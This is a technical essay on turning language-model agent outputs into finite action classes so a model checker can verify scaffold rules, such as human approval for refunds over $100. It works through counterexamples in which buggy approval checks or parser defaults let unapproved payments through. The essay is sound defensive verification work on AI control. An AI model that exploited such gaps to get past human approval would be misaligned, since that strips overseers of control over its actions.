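# Abstracting free-text language model outputs into finite action alphabets for model checking

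## What a model checker needs from a language model's output

Model checking automatically checks whether a system with finitely many states has a stated property. It dates from the early 1980s, and engineers have used it on circuits, communication protocols, device drivers and other systems where ordinary testing can miss a rare but damaging sequence of events. A language model agent is a newer kind of system. It joins a large language model, which only produces text, to ordinary code that turns the text into actions such as reading a file or paying out money. This code, called the scaffold, builds the prompts, parses the outputs, runs the tools and keeps the state. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls it the harness and catalogues thirty design decisions that go into one.

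A model checker must check every case, but a language model can return any text. Engineers therefore sort all possible outputs into a finite set of classes, called the alphabet, and the checker branches over the classes instead of the texts. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the classes so that a result about the simplified system also holds for the real agent.

### What the checker does

A state records everything a system's next step can depend on. A transition is one permitted step from a state to the next. States and transitions form a graph, and every run of the system is a path through it from a starting state. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe a typical model checker as having three parts: a language for stating properties, a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a search procedure.

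The checker starts with a list containing the initial state. It adds every new state that one transition can reach from a state on the list, and repeats this until it finds no more, testing the property as it goes. If the search finishes without a violation, the property holds on every run of the modelled system, including runs that no tester would have thought to try. If the checker finds a violation, it prints the path that led there, which is called a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking only for the counterexamples.

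*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming email as urgent or normal, drafts a reply and sends it. A developer adds a drafting step to the branch for normal mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so normal mail stops at the draft stage. A filter that inspects the agent's messages as it runs cannot catch this until a normal email arrives. The paper's tool searches the graph of steps before anyone runs the agent, and reports the path from start through classify, router and normal handler to draft response, where the email gets stuck. The tool found structural faults in 27% of 18 workflows. Xavier and colleagues built those workflows themselves, so the figure is evidence that the tool detects such faults but doesn't show how common they are.

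Clarke and colleagues estimated that exhaustive search can handle about a million states when it enumerates them one by one. Compact representations of large sets of states let it handle many more, but only in systems regular enough to compress.

### Safety and liveness

The checker's search depends on the kind of property. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens on any run, for example that two processes never write to the same record at once. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens on every run, for example that every customer who writes in gets an answer.

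*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P, so no finite beginning is enough to violate it. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program that must finish with the right answer must never finish with a wrong one (safety) and must eventually finish (liveness).

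Safety and liveness claims have different kinds of counterexamples. A safety violation is a finite path that a person can read from start to end. To refute a liveness claim, the checker must show an infinite run in which the required event never happens, which in a finite graph means a path that leads into a loop. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness claim into a safety claim. "The customer eventually gets an answer" is liveness, but "the customer gets an answer within 8 model calls" is safety, because eight calls without an answer are enough to refute it.

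Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter Computer Things that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A safety proof for an agent doesn't show that the agent is useful, so somebody has to measure its usefulness separately.

### Fifty tokens of free text

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that it picks one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. With a round 200,000, the number of different outputs exactly 50 tokens long is

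200,000⁵⁰ = 2⁵⁰ × 10²⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶⁵.

Fifty tokens is two or three sentences. Including shorter outputs barely increases the total. Different token sequences can spell the same text, so there are fewer distinct texts than token sequences, but the 95 printable keyboard characters alone give about 10⁹⁹ texts of fifty characters.

A cap on output length makes the set of possible outputs finite, so in principle a checker could check each one. With a cap of fifty tokens, checking a billion outputs a second would take about 10²⁵⁶ seconds for a single call. The scaffold adds each output to the transcript, the full record of prompts, outputs and tool results so far, and sends the transcript back with the next call. Under the same cap, an agent that calls the model eight times has around 10²¹²⁰ possible histories, even if every tool result is the same.

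Almost all of this variety makes no difference to what the scaffold does next. "Your refund is on its way" and "We have refunded you" lead it to take the same branch. The scaffold's parser turns each raw response into a tool call, a message or an error, and the rest of the code works from that result. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) abstracts at the same point. It leaves out the language model's internal state, treats the language model as emitting a tool call, a plain message to the user or an end of turn, and assumes only that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect.

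Joshi treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision" and describes a design that makes the distinctions explicit. A table maps facts about the reply to one action, and a programmer can test it row by row, provided the code first gathers those facts in one place. The rows of such a table are a good first draft of the alphabet. Other scaffolds scatter the same decisions over many early exits, and Joshi complains that nobody can list them. Anyone who wants to model check such a scaffold still has to list those decisions.

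### Arbitrary choice

The classes define what the language model can return, but the checker also needs a rule for which class comes back on a given call. The usual rule is that any of them might. Verification tools call this arbitrary choice havoc or nondeterminism. Unlike randomness, it involves no probabilities, and the checker explores every option at every call, including absurd ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes how to model an agent this way. The states hold the agent's task state, memory and history of tool calls, the transitions are its actions, and labels on the states record facts such as whether the user has authenticated. The language model is a non-deterministic oracle, a black box that may answer anything.

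Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, write the model call in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, as a method with no body. A proof can then rely only on the type of the returned value, so it must hold for every value of that type. They did this for PocketFlow, a small agent framework, with an interface of four kinds of action, and proved among other things that the agent reads files only inside its workspace and calls only tools on an approved list. Their proof is deductive and enumerates no states, but like a model checker it covers every action the type allows the model to return. They prove that the step from a returned action to its effect is safe, which doesn't require proving anything about the model itself.

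One could instead include the actual network in the check. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) queries the real model at every reachable state, follows only the action it returns, and passes the resulting chain of states to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The results are exact for that model, but the method covers only models that decide from the current state alone, in an environment already modelled with finitely many actions per state. It also relies on fixed random seeds to make each answer repeatable. This is a poor fit for a customer-service agent, whose transcript grows as strangers type into it. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) allows memory and checks properties in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for claims about runs. Its examples are agents based on feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and state-space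 models, which differ from a commercial language model whose weights the agent's builder usually cannot see.

Moon and Varshney prefer arbitrary choice mainly because the result does not depend on the model's capability, training or alignment. The proof covers every action of a given type, whichever model chooses it, so it remains valid if the builder replaces the model. It also remains valid if a customer pastes hostile instructions into the chat, because those instructions can only make the model return an action the proof already covers.

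There is also a practical gain, which may be the bigger one for model checking. If any class can follow any history, the checker needs to store only the parts of the history on which the scaffold branches. Its state then consists of some counters and flags, and does not have to distinguish the 10²¹²⁰ transcripts.

Treating the model's output as an arbitrary choice makes the analysis pessimistic. The checker will report runs that no competent model would produce, and any liveness claim that depends on the model returning useful output fails, because the model may return useless output at every call. Arbitrary choice also covers only what passes through the interface. Moon and Varshney therefore assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent goes through the typed actions. If a refund agent can also reach the payment service from a command line, a proof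 about its refund tool does not cover payments made that way. They also trust the parser to produce a well-formed action, so their proof does not cover the step from raw text to typed action. For a model checker, the classification of raw text has to cover that step.

### The refund agent

The example for the rest of the argument is a small agent with fixed rules that handles messages from a shop's customers about their orders. It has three tools: `lookup_order` fetches an order's details, `issue_refund` pays money back on an order, and `send_message` writes to the customer. The scaffold applies the following rules, whatever the model returns.

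- It rejects a refund on another customer's order.
- It holds any refund above $100 until a human has decided on it. An approval covers one exact call, meaning the same tool with the same order and the same amount.
- It allows one refund per run.
- It allows at most 8 model calls per run.
- It ends the run after three unusable outputs in a row.

A refund of exactly $100 needs no approval, and a usable output sets the count of unusable ones back to zero.

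The property is that whenever `issue_refund` executes with order *o* and an amount *a* above $100, a human has already approved `issue_refund` with that same *o* and *a*. This is a safety property because once a refund has gone out without the required approval, no later step can make the run satisfy the property. Checking it requires a state that records how many of the 8 calls the run has used, how many unusable outputs have just come in a row, which refund is waiting for a decision, which call the human approved, and whether a refund has already gone out.

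Suppose a programmer gets one detail wrong. The scaffold stores the approval as a yes-or-no mark on the order, and lets the model issue the call again once the human has answered. The checker would then print something like this:

1. The model returns `issue_refund` for order 17, $150. The scaffold holds it.
2. A human approves. The scaffold marks order 17 as approved.
3. The model returns `issue_refund` for order 17, $900. The scaffold finds the mark and pays.

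Perhaps no model has ever done this, but the checker tries it anyway because it treats the model's output as an arbitrary choice. The fix is for the scaffold to store the approved call and compare the new one with it. The example also shows why the property has to specify the exact call. One check in *Agentproof* establishes that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval step. The faulty scaffold would pass this check because its path includes that step. The $900 still goes out because the error is in the call's arguments, which a graph of steps omits.

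The property still holds if the human approves a refund because of a misleading summary, or if the agent never refunds anybody. The claim that every run ends is a separate liveness property. The limit of 8 calls nearly guarantees it even if we don't trust the model, but a run can still wait forever for a human who never answers.

### The order of the work

Someone who sets out to verify an agent of this kind has eight jobs, and each leans on the ones before it.

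1. Sort every possible output into classes, with nothing left over. For the refund agent these are mostly tool choices and kinds of refund, plus text that the parser cannot use.
2. Make the software enforce the classes, through a schema (a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values) and through decoding that blocks any token that would break it.
3. Replace order numbers and dollar amounts with the answers to yes-or-no questions such as "is the amount above $100?".
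4. Decide what to do about free text whose meaning matters, such as a message that promises a refund.
5. Establish what a proof over the classes implies for the real agent, and why it carries over.
6. Count the states that branching on the model's output produces.
7. Cut that number down until the search finishes.
8. Where the worst case is too blunt an answer, replace arbitrary choice with measured probabilities.

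## Sorting every possible output into classes

A scaffold already sorts the responses it receives, because its code can do only a limited number of things with them. After the parser reads a response, the dispatcher runs a tool, reports an error or ends the run. The first job is therefore mostly to read the code, find every path a response can take through the parser and dispatcher, and make one class for each.

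### Reading the classes off the code

Let R be the set of all raw responses and B the finite set of branches in the code. If the code sends each response r to exactly one branch p(r), then the class for a branch b is

{ r ∈ R : p(r) = b }.

Every response has exactly one value of p, so these classes partition R, meaning that they cover it without overlapping. The size of R doesn't matter, because nobody needs to list the responses. But p has to be defined for all of them. If a response causes a library exception that no code catches, the agent crashes, and a finite model without a crash branch omits that behavior.

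The reading goes in four steps.

1. Start where the raw response enters the scaffold and follow it until the code does something: runs a tool, writes to the transcript, changes a counter or stops.
2. Write down every branch on the way, including those that nobody chose deliberately, such as exceptions, timeouts, a final `else` and default values for missing fields.
3. Merge branches that do the same thing.
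4. Move all the decisions into one function that takes a response and returns the name of a class, and let the dispatcher act on that name alone.

The fourth step requires changing the code, but the change is worthwhile because the finite model and the real agent then use the same list of classes, which a programmer can test directly. Otherwise the list exists only in the verifier's notes and can go out of date with the next commit.

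Two responses belong in one class only if the scaffold would treat them alike in every state it can be in. A $50 refund and a $900 refund fail this test because the scaffold holds one and pays the other. For now, the refund class keeps the order number and amount as arguments, and a later step reduces them to yes-or-no questions.

Two messages that differ only in wording can share a class unless the scaffold checks the transcript's wording, for example to bring in a human whenever the word "lawyer" appears.

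### Seven classes for the refund agent

For the refund agent the reading gives seven classes.

| Class | Responses in it | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One valid `lookup_order` call | Fetches the order and shows it to the model |
| Refund | One valid `issue_refund` call | Applies the refund rules, then pays, holds or rejects |
| Message | One valid `send_message` call | Writes to the customer and carries on |
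| Final answer | Text with no tool call and a normal ending | Sends the text to the customer and ends the run |
| Refusal | A response that carries the provider's refusal mark | Tries again with a second model |
| Truncated | A response that ran into a length limit | Tries again with a higher limit |
| Malformed | Everything else | Reports the error to the model and asks again |

The first four classes count as usable outputs, and refusal, truncated and malformed count as unusable. A refund request for another customer's order is still usable because it parsed correctly, even though the scaffold then rejected it under one of its rules. The classes record how the parser interpreted the response, and whether the scaffold grants the request depends on the scaffold's state.

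Some responses fit more than one description, so the classifier applies its tests in a fixed order:

1. If the provider marks the response as a refusal, the class is refusal.
2. If the response ran into a length limit, the class is truncated.
3. If it stopped to call a tool, and contains exactly one call, to a known tool, with valid arguments, the class is the one for that tool.
4. If it ended normally, with some text and no call, the class is final answer.
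5. Otherwise the class is malformed.

The length test comes before the tool test because a truncated tool call can be parsed as a valid one. If the model is writing a $150 refund and hits the length limit after the digits 15, a lenient parser that adds the missing bracket would produce a well-formed $15 refund.

### Mapping the stop reasons

The classifier gets much of its information from a field in which the provider reports why generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for this field. OpenAI's *Chat* reference lists five, and AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which covers models on Amazon's Bedrock service, lists nine. These values map onto the refund agent's classes as follows.

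| Class | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, refund, message | `tool_use` | `tool_calls` | `tool_use` |
| Final answer | `end_turn` | `stop` | `end_turn` |
| Refusal | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `guardrail_intervened`, `content_filtered` |
| Truncated | `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded` | `length` | `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded` |
| Malformed | `stop_sequence`, `pause_turn` | `function_call` | `stop_sequence`, `malformed_model_output`, `malformed_tool_use` |

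Part of the last row is specific to the refund agent, which treats the stop-sequence and `function_call` values as errors because it has no use for them. A stop sequence is a string the developer chooses to halt generation, and this agent sets none. OpenAI has deprecated `function_call` in favour of `tool_calls`. An agent that did set stop sequences would need to decide what each one means.

The stop reason alone does not determine the class. When it indicates a tool call, the arguments may still be unusable. OpenAI warns that the model does not always produce valid JSON, the structured text format used for arguments, and may invent parameters that the tool does not have. None of OpenAI's five stop reasons indicates that the model itself refused. Such a refusal appears in a separate refusal field of the message, so a classifier that reads only the stop reason would class it as a final answer.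 A model can also decline in ordinary prose without any marker, and that response is classed as a final answer even if the classifier checks the refusal field.

The field can also be wrong. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had set a limit of 200 tokens describes a cut-off reply whose status was reported as complete. The classifier would label that reply a final answer. The classes would still form a partition, since the reply belongs to exactly one of them, but a reply classed as a final answer may be unfinished. The class guarantees only that the provider reported a normal ending and the parser found text.

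Providers differ in how finely they divide failures. Google Cloud has separate values for forbidden terms, prohibited content, possible copyright violations and sensitive personal information, which the refund agent files under refusal. It also has a value for an invalid function call. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* adds values for a tool call when the request enabled no tools, for too many consecutive calls and for a malformed response. These belong under malformed. OpenAI's newer Responses interface gives four reasons for an incomplete response: a token limit, a message limit, a content filter, and `steered`, meaning generation stopped to take in new instructions. The refund agent sends no instructions midway, so it would treat `steered` as malformed. It would treat the message limit the same way.

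Providers' lists of stop reasons change. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, documents its list as open in *ChatCompletionFinishReason* and assigns unknown values the type "Unrecognized". Anthropic returns the stop reason for a full context window by default only on Claude 4.5 and later models, so upgrading the model can introduce a stop reason that the code has never handled. Client code with a closed list then throws an exception. Proofs that treat the model's output as an arbitrary choice are meant to hold when the model changes, but they do so only if the classifier has a class for values not yet documented.

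A request can also fail because of a rate limit or a server error, leaving no response to classify. The refund agent catches the failure and passes the classifier an empty response with an unknown stop reason, which counts as malformed. This is crude, since three network failures in a row end the run, but it puts every outcome of a model call into one of the seven classes. Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, so this error handling does not catch them.

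### Checking that nothing is left over

The fifth test, "otherwise malformed", catches every output the first four miss, and the fixed order ensures that each output gets only one class. The programmer may still write a test wrongly or put the tests in the wrong order, but a finite table of facts will expose most such mistakes.

For the refund agent, the classifier uses four facts about a response:

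- the stop reason, which has Anthropic's seven values plus "anything else"
- whether there is any text
- whether there are no tool calls, one, or several
- if there are calls, whether all are valid, whether a known tool has bad arguments, or whether some tool is unknown

A response without calls has 8 × 2 = 16 combinations of these facts, and a response with calls has 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96. A test can run the classifier on all 112 rows and compare each answer with one that a person wrote.

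Under the rules above, 14 rows are refusals, 28 are truncated, and 67 are malformed. Two rows give a tool class, which depends on the tool's name, and one gives a final answer. These counts don't show how often each class occurs, and nearly all of a good model's outputs will fall in the three usable rows. But an adversarial customer may be able to push the model into any of the others, and a programmer who tests only with ordinary conversations will rarely see them.

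The table does not cover the code that extracts the four facts from the raw response, because that code's input is unbounded and no finite table can list every case. Programmers usually test this code on many random and damaged responses to check that it never crashes or hangs. Some languages also let the compiler check that the dispatcher handles every class name, which catches classes added to the classifier but not to the dispatcher. Neither method proves that the extraction is correct, so a proof about the classes is based on an unverified assumption unless someone verifies the extraction code separately.

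### Awkward responses

In *Responses*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a single response that contained a usable final answer and several tool calls, one of them to a nonexistent tool named "search". The user asked whether to return an error for the missing tool or ignore the calls and keep the answer. Either can work, but the programmer has to choose before anyone builds the finite model, because the choice determines what the classes mean.

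An unknown tool name is the easiest case. The refund agent classifies the output as malformed and sends the model an error listing its three tools. The scaffold should not guess at the nearest match, because silently turning `refund_order` into `issue_refund` would add responses to the refund class that the programmer never considered.

If a response contains several tool calls and the scaffold runs them all, the response is a sequence of classes rather than a single class. With three tools and up to four calls, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sequences. The alphabet stays small if the checker takes one step per call and the state records that more calls from the same response are waiting. The order of checks and executions then matters. Suppose a response contains two refunds and the scaffold tests both against its rules before it executes either. Neither test finds an earlier refund, so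 both payments go out and the agent breaks its limit of one refund per run. The refund agent avoids these problems by accepting one call per response and treating more as malformed. A reply in the forum thread suggests switching off parallel calls in the request, which makes such responses rarer, but the classifier still tests for them.

Many models explain what they are about to do, so text often appears next to a tool call. In these outputs, the call determines the class. The refund agent keeps the text in the transcript and does not send it to the customer, because sending it would give the lookup class a second effect that its definition omits. OpenAI offers an optional label that marks a message as intermediate commentary or as the final answer. The label helps a scaffold that shows progress notes, but the classifier still needs a rule for responses without it.

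Responses can also be empty. Anthropic describes replies of two or three tokens with no content and a normal stop reason, typically after a tool result, when the model has treated its turn as finished. The refund agent classifies them as malformed because there is no text to send. Anthropic says resending the same transcript won't help and recommends adding a new user message that asks the model to continue. The malformed branch therefore has to add something to the transcript, or three identical empty replies will end the run.

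A response can be both empty and truncated. *Responses API* (2026), a user's report, describes reasoning models that used their whole token allowance on reasoning and returned no message. The fixed order classifies these responses as truncated, which is useful because a higher token limit may fix the problem.

Paused turns arise only with tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as web search. By default, Anthropic pauses a turn after ten rounds of such tools and expects the scaffold to send the response back unchanged. An agent with server tools needs a separate class for paused turns, because the scaffold should neither retry nor report an error. It also needs a limit on how often it resumes. Server tools bypass the dispatcher, so the classes do not record their effects. OpenAI lets the developer cap the number of calls to its built-in tools and ignores any attempts beyond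 the cap. The refund agent has no server tools and files a paused turn under malformed.

The "truncated" class includes cases where the context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in and produce together, is full. Raising the output limit, the usual remedy for truncation, does not help here because the transcript stays as long as it was, so the agent will probably fail twice more and stop. A scaffold that shortens its transcript at this point has a different branch, so it needs a separate class for a full context window.

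### Unreadable output turned into an action

Some parsers return an ordinary action instead of reporting failure when they cannot read a response, as the parser in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* may do with a predefined default. This does not break the partition, because the unreadable text joins the class of the default action. The finite model is wrong, however, if it contains a malformed class that adds one to a count and queries the language model again, while the code has no such branch. The checker then explores runs that the agent cannot produce and misses some that it can.

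A common form of the mistake is to treat every response without a tool call as the answer. Anthropic publishes a short sample loop that runs the tools if the stop reason is `tool_use` and otherwise returns the response as final. This sorts outputs into two classes, so refusals, paused turns and half-finished sentences all count as answers. A longer handler on the same page names five stop reasons, but its last branch, for normal endings "and other cases", returns whatever text it finds or an empty string, so a stop reason added later would also count as an answer. Featherless' *FinishReason*, from the documentation of an agent toolkit, warns against treating every response without a tool call as final, because truncated and filtered turns then pass as finished ones. The toolkit still uses the presence of tool calls to decide whether to continue, and only records the finish reason.

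Defaults inside a tool call can cost money. Suppose the model returns `issue_refund` for order 17, which cost $150, and leaves out the amount:

1. The approval check reads the missing amount as zero, finds it below $100 and lets the call through.
2. The payment code reads a missing amount as a full refund and pays $150.

No human has approved anything, and the agent has violated the property from the first section. Each default is reasonable on its own. A single classifier that runs before both pieces of code would have labeled the response malformed, and neither piece would have received it.

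The finite model also needs the malformed class's real effects on the scaffold's counters. If the model omitted the three unusable classes, the checker would prove that every run ending before the eighth call ends with a final answer. Including them lets the checker find the counterexample, in which three malformed outputs in a row end the run before the customer has received a reply.

Real code may handle bad output differently from how its author intended, especially when a library sits in between. In *Empty shell commands when mixed shell tool with function tools*, a developer reports that a tool call with no commands made OpenAI's agent toolkit throw an exception. A scaffold that didn't catch the exception would stop on the first bad output, so a finite model that allows three bad outputs would be wrong. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*,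 developers complain that Google's service reports an invalid call as a finish reason instead of passing the call on, so their code cannot tell the model what to correct. For the refund agent, this output belongs to the same class, but the agent can only tell the model that the call was invalid.

### How much unusable output to expect

The proof treats the choice of output class as arbitrary, so it does not depend on how often each class occurs. Those frequencies still matter when deciding how much effort the malformed branch deserves. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran five versions of a question-answering agent 47 times in all, with a small 8-billion-parameter model and five questions that each required four retrieval steps. Two of the versions had no checks on the model's output. In ten runs with a 12-step limit, these two versions used every step and never called the tool that submits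 an answer. In ten more runs without a limit, they called a single tool repeatedly until the provider cut them off. A version with checks and no separate planning stage answered in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. Its second pass reproduced its first exactly, so the eight answers cover four of the five questions.

Some checks were ordinary code that tested, among other things, whether an answer was present, non-empty and of the right type. These rejected 24 outputs, and 8 of the retries produced a different answer that the agent accepted. The other checks used a second call to the same language model as a judge, which rejected 3 outputs and led to 1 correction.

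Afoud and Wu conclude that malformed, empty, mistyped, repeated and placeholder outputs dominate at every model size they examined. They give no count for each type, so the study does not provide a malformed-output rate that others could use. Their claim about larger models relies on exploratory runs outside the controlled comparison. In those runs, the agents without checks mostly kept to the required format and failed by giving fluent but unsupported answers. The effect of the checks is also unclear because the checked versions had loop controls too, including one that refuses to execute an identical call twice. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have prevented the endless repetition.

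The scaffold can only recognise a repeated lookup by keeping a record of earlier calls, because the fifth identical lookup looks just like the first. "Repeated" therefore belongs in the state rather than in an output class. The refund agent does not detect repeated lookups, so only its limit of 8 calls stops them.

In the second case, the response was the submit command with three dots in place of an answer. All seven code checks on answers accepted it, but the judge caught it. The judge's objection later took three lines of code to express. A partition that covers every output can still put a useless one in a usable class, and the remedy is to move the boundary once someone notices.

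### Coarser and finer alphabets

Seven classes suit the refund agent's rules, but other properties need other alphabets. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* uses one for skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. Each skill declares a finite set D of capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. A function in the scaffold maps each tool call to the capability it requires if that capability is in D, and to a single "deny" symbol otherwise. This gives |D| + 1 symbols, however many different tool calls the model could make. With ten capabilities and eight calls there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences, which a computer can enumerate. The paper puts a typical horizon at around 100 calls, and a computer cannot enumerate 11¹⁰⁰ sequences, so checking that horizon depends on a solver that does not go through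 them one by one.

For the refund agent, this alphabet has four symbols: lookup, refund, message and deny. They are enough to prove that the agent never uses a tool outside its list. They cannot express the approval property, because they carry no amounts, and none of them represents truncated or unreadable output. The paper's interface does include an end of turn, but if a verifier recorded truncated output that way, the finite model would stop where the real scaffold tries again, and the checker would miss everything after the retry. The paper's guarantee also does not cover text that the model writes directly to the user, since this involves no capability. A model could disclose confidential information that way without violating the property.

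An alphabet can also have levels. The top level gives an event's broad category, such as memory, tools, outside services or people. The next gives the operation (read, write, invoke, confirm), and the lowest gives the particular resource, such as one tool or one memory address. A verifier can then state each property at the level it requires. "No write without confirmation" uses only operations, while "never read the payroll file" needs the resource. Naming individual resources can make the alphabet very large. If the refund agent's alphabet named every order, a shop with 10,000 orders would have 20,001 classes for tool calls, with a lookup and a refund for each order and one class for messages. Checking the approval property requires knowing whether two calls concern the same order, but not which order it is.

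Classes of this kind can also be used to check logs, which is easily confused with model checking. A program translates the log of a finished run into a sequence of classes and tests the sequence against a property. This takes little compute and finds real violations, but it covers only the choices the model made in the recorded runs. If the model never returned a second refund call after an approval in those runs, the log check doesn't test what the scaffold would do with one, whereas a model checker tries that call from every state it reaches.

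## Enforcing the classes with output schemas

The refund agent's classifier sorts a response after the model has written it. Constrained decoding can prevent many responses that would fall in the malformed class, such as a refund call with no amount. The developer writes a schema for each tool, and at each step of generation, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the schema.

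### From schema to mask

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary code picks one. Constrained decoding changes only the picking. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure for developers, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give it formally. It goes like this:

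1. Convert the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the texts the schema permits.
2. Turn the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text and keeps track of its position in the rules.
3. Before each token, use the automaton to find every token that could come next, and set the probability of all the others to zero. The list of permitted and blocked tokens is the mask.
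4. Pick a token from those that remain, advance the automaton over it, and return to step 3 until the output is complete.

Engines do most of the first two steps once per schema, so the first request with a new schema is slower. In 2024, OpenAI said the delay was under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones.

Let V be the vocabulary, L the set of texts the schema permits, and x the text so far. Li and colleagues define the valid next tokens as

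c(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some text y }.

A token is valid if at least one way of finishing the text remains after it. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the engine samples a valid v with probability

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over all u in c(x).

Here is a schema for the arguments of `issue_refund`, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"order":  {"type": "integer"},
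                "amount": {"type": "integer"}},
 "required": ["order", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Without optional spaces, it becomes a grammar of two rules:

```
call    →  {"order": integer ,"amount": integer }
integer →  an optional minus sign, then 0 or digits that don't start with 0
```

Suppose the model is about to refund $150 on order 17. The split into tokens below is only illustrative, because each model has its own vocabulary.

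| Text so far | Some valid next tokens | Some blocked tokens | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{`, `{"` | `Sure`, `I` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `order`, `ord` | `amount`, `reason` | `order` |
| `{"order` | `"`, `":` | `_id` | `":` |
| `{"order":` | `1`, `17`, `-` | `"`, `null` | `17` |
| `{"order":17` | `0`, `,`, `,"` | `}`, `.` | `,"` |
| `{"order":17,"` | `amount` | `order`, `reason` | `amount` |
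| `{"order":17,"amount` | `"`, `":` | `_usd` | `":` |
| `{"order":17,"amount":` | `15`, `150`, `900`, `-` | `$`, `"`, `null` | `150` |
| `{"order":17,"amount":150` | `0`, `}` | `,`, `.` | `}` |
| `{"order":17,"amount":150}` | the end-of-output token | everything else | the end-of-output token |

Suppose that, when generating the refund amount, the model gives `$` a probability of 0.75, `150` 0.20 and `900` 0.05. The mask removes the dollar sign, and the other two rise to 0.80 and 0.20, keeping the same ratio. Both amounts fit the schema, so the mask doesn't favor the correct one.

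Computing the mask quickly is the hard part, because one token can span several pieces of the grammar (a vocabulary may contain `0}` as well as `0` and `}`). An engine that tests tokens one at a time must test 128,000 at every step for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The small refund schema needs only a finite-state automaton, whose masks an engine can compute in advance. The Outlines engine takes this approach, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). Recursive schemas, in which an object can contain objects of its own kind, need an automaton with a stack to record the open brackets. Whether a token is valid can then depend on entries deep in the stack. XGrammar, another engine, precomputes masks for the tokens that don't depend on the stack and tests the rest during generation. Li and colleagues precompute masks for all tokens and report mask computation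 up to 30 times faster for JSON.

Some engines gain speed by being less exact. One earlier method looks only at the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through. A verifier who relies on a schema needs to know whether the engine allows invalid tokens.

### What a strict schema guarantees

When a tool definition sets `strict: true`, OpenAI guarantees that the generated arguments match the schema, provided the schema uses only the JSON Schema features OpenAI supports. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a setting with the same name that covers both the tool's name and its inputs.

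For the refund agent, this prevents the unapproved payment that a call with no amount could cause. If `amount` is a required field, the mask blocks the closing bracket until the model has written an amount. The problem can return if the developer wants the field to be optional. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* requires every field and suggests imitating an optional one by allowing null as its value. The approval check and the payment code can handle a null amount differently, just as they did a missing one.

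Both providers document two exceptions to schema conformance. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a response that reaches the token limit may be cut off before the JSON is complete. The mask only ensures that the text so far could still become valid, so it allows a partial output such as `{"order":17,"amount":15`. The refund agent already has separate classes for refusals and truncated responses, and it checks for them first.

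Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalization of string values in a fixed list. If a field permits "original card" and "store credit", the model may return "store Credit" with a normal stop reason and no error, and code that compares the strings exactly will match neither. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing. A schema for the model's JSON answer doesn't constrain its tool calls, so each tool needs its own strict setting. One request can hold at most 20 strict tools, so a request with 30 tools has at least ten whose arguments may violate their schemas. Anthropic recommends reserving the strict setting for tools where a violation would cause real problems.

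In 2024, OpenAI also warned that strict schemas did not work with parallel tool calls and told developers to turn parallel calls off. Doing so does not limit the refund agent, which accepts only one call per response.

The two providers support different parts of JSON Schema:

| Feature | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values (`enum`) | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | Yes, apart from capitalization |
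| Numeric limits (`minimum`, `maximum`) | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No |
| Regular expressions (`pattern`) | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Yes, without lookahead, backreferences or large repeat ranges |
| Optional fields | No, only a value of null | Yes, up to 24 per request |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No |

Sending an unsupported schema feature normally produces an error, but Anthropic's client libraries can hide the problem. Given a field with `minimum: 1`, most of the helper functions delete the limit, add a note about it to the field's description and send the field's type as a plain integer. Some helpers then check the response against the original schema, but at least one, the TypeScript function for raw JSON schemas, does not, so nothing enforces the limit in the source code. Where a helper does check, the scaffold needs to catch responses that fail and assign them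 to the malformed class.

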